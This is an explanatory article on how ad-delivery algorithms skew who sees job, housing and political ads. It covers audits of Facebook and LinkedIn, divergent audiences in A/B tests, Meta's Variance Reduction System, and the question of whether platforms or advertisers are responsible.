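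Suppose an employer bids $10 per job application, and the platform predicts that 0.12% of men and 0.10% of women who see the ad will apply. The platform multiplies the bid by the predicted chance of an application, so it values 1,000 impressions at $12 for men and $10 for women. If the strongest rival bids $11 per 1,000 impressions for everyone, the employer's ad wins every auction for a man and none for a woman, although men are predicted to be only a fifth more likely to apply. Real bids and predictions vary from person to person, so the split is rarely this complete, but an auction can still turn a small difference in predictions into a large difference in who sees the ad.

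A reach objective counts each new person equally, whether a man or a woman, but the audience can still be uneven if one group costs more to reach. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) gives the example of ads for science and technology careers that Lambrecht and Tucker intended for both men and women. The ads reached more men because competition among advertisers made women more expensive to reach. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar effect for one Facebook ad run with different daily budgets. Its audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones.

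### Isolating the platform's predictions

Two studies from 2019 separated the effect of Facebook's predictions from the effects of the advertiser's targeting and competition from other advertisers. In the first, Ali, Korolova and colleagues ran ads for 11 kinds of job at the same time, with the same budget and a click objective, and targeted the same audience. Competition affected all the ads alike. Even so, 90% of the people who saw the ads for lumber jobs were men, while 85% of those who saw the ads for supermarket cashier jobs were women.

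People's reactions to the ads might have caused this, so the researchers also ran ads with pictures that were 98% transparent. Viewers saw a white square, but software could still read the picture. With a reach objective and all US adults as the target, the audience was about 60% men for ads with hidden pictures meant to appeal to men, and about 45% men for those meant to appeal to women. Viewers couldn't react to pictures they couldn't see, so the difference must have come from Facebook's automated reading of the ad.

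In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran identical-looking political ads on Facebook that sent everyone who clicked to the same voter registration page. When Facebook's software checked the link, however, it received a page from Donald Trump's campaign, Bernie Sanders's campaign or a neutral site. Under a reach objective, the "Sanders" version cost 1.5 times as much as the "Trump" version to show to the same number of conservatives.

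In a separate test with real campaign ads, the researchers found no significant skew among political donors, perhaps because Facebook knew too little about them. Both studies describe Facebook as it was in 2019 and cover only the ads the researchers ran.

### Two job ads with similar requirements

An uneven audience for a job ad might reflect differences in who is qualified, and US law lets employers favour people with the qualifications a job requires. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed an audit to rule out this explanation (*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, 2021). In February 2021 they ran pairs of ads for real jobs that had similar requirements but were at employers whose workforces differed in makeup.

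| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of such jobs at jewellers) |

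Someone who can deliver pizza can also deliver groceries, so if a platform considered only qualifications, the Domino's and Instacart ads should reach the same mix of men and women. The researchers ran both ads in a pair at the same time, to the same roughly balanced audience, with neutral words and pictures. They repeated each test on three audiences.

LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers targeted men in half of North Carolina's counties and women in the other half, then inferred gender from location.

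They compared the share of women in the two audiences with a standard test:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of impressions, and s is the share of women in both audiences combined. Chance alone produces a Z beyond 1.96 in either direction only 5% of the time.

In one LinkedIn run, women accounted for 233 of the 474 Domino's impressions with a known gender (49%) and 232 of the 426 Instacart impressions (54%). This gap could be due to chance (z ≈ 1.6). Only one of the nine LinkedIn runs passed the significance threshold, and only narrowly. Even if LinkedIn delivered every ad evenly, there would be a 37% chance of at least one such result in nine runs. But with about 450 usable impressions per ad, a gap of less than 6.5 percentage points wouldn't have passed the threshold, so the audit could have missed a small skew.

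All nine Facebook runs with a conversion objective passed. The Instacart and Netflix ads reached a larger share of women than the Domino's and Nvidia ads, consistent with the gender differences between the companies' workforces. For the sales jobs, the Z-score was at least 11. With 2,000 impressions per ad, a Z-score of 11 would mean a gap of about 17 percentage points.

The researchers then repeated the Facebook tests with a reach objective. The gaps were smaller for all three jobs, but seven of the nine runs still passed, so choosing reach seems to reduce the skew without removing it. This comparison is less well controlled than the one between paired ads because the researchers ran the two objectives at different times and on different audiences. They didn't test reach on LinkedIn.

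### Ad tests that compare two audiences

The gap between two ads' audiences, which the auditors wanted to measure, also makes it harder for an advertiser to tell which ad is better. In an A/B test, the platform randomly divides people into groups and makes each group eligible for one ad. It still chooses who in each group sees that ad, so the two audiences can differ. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

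Suppose a shop tests two ads and gets these results.

| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men in the audience | 80% | 40% |
| Click rate among men | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Click rate among women | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Overall click rate | 3.6% | 3.1% |

Ad B does better with both men and women, but ad A wins the test because the platform showed it mostly to men, who click more. If the shop plans to run the winner on the same platform with the same settings, ad A may still be the right choice. If it wants to print one of the ads on a poster that everyone will see, it should use ad B.

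Burtch and colleagues measured how common such differences were in 181,890 A/B tests on Meta from spring 2025. They compared audiences on 86 characteristics, including age, gender and the numbers Meta uses to summarise each person when ranking ads. They counted a difference as meaningful if it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the gap between an audience that is 45% male and one that is 55% male.

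| Tests | Share of differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|
| All A/B tests | 22% |
| A/B tests with matched settings, conversion objective | 14.4% |
| A/B tests with matched settings, awareness objective | 5.1% |
| Tests against a group that sees no ad | 0.16% |

Part of the 22% arises because advertisers often give the two versions different budgets, audiences or objectives. The middle rows cover only tests in which these settings and the bidding were the same for both versions. Conversion tests were smaller on average, which makes chance differences larger, but chance can't fully explain the larger differences in these tests. In conversion tests, 32% of the comparisons were statistically significant, compared with 18% in awareness tests and the 5% expected by chance alone. An awareness objective, such as reach, gives the platform less reason to look for a particular kind of person. The pattern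 agrees with the 2021 audit and is based on far more ads, but advertisers chose their own objectives, and those who chose different ones may also have differed in other ways.

The last row covers trials that measure an ad's incremental effect. Meta selects people for both groups in the same way and then withholds the ad from one group, so the audiences match.

For an A/B test that compares only the ads themselves, Burtch and colleagues recommend a reach objective and identical audiences, budgets, bids and schedules. The advertiser should also choose by hand where the ads appear, since Meta's automatic placement can show one ad mostly on Instagram and the other mostly on Facebook. Showing each person the ad about once helps too.

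Very few advertisers do all this. The researchers found only three such tests in their original sample and 17 more over two years, with little or no sign of unequal audiences. They also examined a test set up this way, with five pictures and 1.8 million impressions, and found no sign of unequal audiences there either. They caution that no settings guarantee equal audiences. Advertisers can check only age and gender themselves, and audiences that match on those two may still differ in other ways.

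### Meta's housing settlement

In June 2022, Meta settled a US government lawsuit over housing ads. According to the Justice Department, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing. The company later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. Under the agreement, court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026.

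Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system works. For each ad, it compares the people who could have seen the ad with those who did:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

A group's eligible share is its share of all the ad impressions that the targeted people received on Meta in the past 30 days. Its actual share is its share of this ad's impressions. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reduce the variance. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta must keep the variance by gender to 10% or less for 91.7% of ads, and the variance by race to 10% or less for 81%.

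The bidding software doesn't use gender or race directly, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the software succeeds, the effect is the same as if it had used them.

Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs they used to study race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. They had to estimate the eligible shares from the ads with the system on, which probably makes the system look more accurate than it is.

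With the correction system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests of one hair-product ad, which Meta otherwise showed mostly to Black users and women, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups being compared.

The target also measures impressions instead of people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

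The system's voluntary extension to job ads may have much less effect than its use on housing ads. The hair ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% Black when the researchers labelled the ad as housing, and 55–60% Black when they labelled it as a job or credit ad. This finding rests on a single ad shown to three audiences.

### Who answers for a skewed audience

The argument for holding advertisers responsible is that they asked for the result. An employer who chooses conversions as the objective tells the platform to show the ad to people who are likely to apply, so if men apply more often, more men will see it. According to Ali and colleagues, Facebook argued in one lawsuit that its advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". It relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that shields online services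 from liability for content that other people supply.

This defence is hard to apply to a reach objective. The employers' ads in the 2021 audit had neutral targeting, and the paired design ruled out qualifications and competition as causes of the remaining gap. Imana and colleagues conclude that the platform is responsible for that gap. They take no position on who is legally liable under a conversion objective, but suggest that a platform may have to prevent the skew or stop offering such objectives for job ads. The housing case was settled, so it didn't resolve the question either.

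The platform also has more knowledge and control than the advertiser. An employer sees the results of its own ad but has nothing to compare them with, and Meta doesn't report viewers' race. Even an employer who notices that few women see its ad can do little to correct this, because platforms bar US advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit ads by gender. Meta can correct skews in who sees an ad. In the 2025 tests, the racial skew fell when its system was on, even though the objective was clicks in both conditions. A platform can therefore pursue an advertiser's objective without accepting whatever audience its predictions produce.

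These are good reasons to hold the platform mainly responsible for the skewed delivery of job and housing ads. They don't excuse an employer who knows that a conversion objective tends to increase the skew and chooses it anyway to get cheaper applications.

Advertisers can do more to balance who sees their ads where platforms allow targeting by gender. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency whose Google Search ads offered help to people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but in 2024 its ads went disproportionately to users Google had labelled male. One remedy is to run separate campaigns for men and women and divide the budget between them.

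Suppose 1,000 impressions cost $8 for men and $12 for women, and a single $1,000 campaign delivers 60% of its impressions to men. Men would receive about 62,500 impressions and women about 41,700. Spending $400 on men and $600 on women would give each group 50,000, but the total would be about 4% lower.

A simple split by gender would exclude everyone whose gender Google can't infer, because Google doesn't let advertisers target that group directly. In early 2025, Corpus and Koenecke tried a version that included them, which they describe as a middle ground, with less skew than a campaign that ignores gender and lower costs than one that targets strictly by it.
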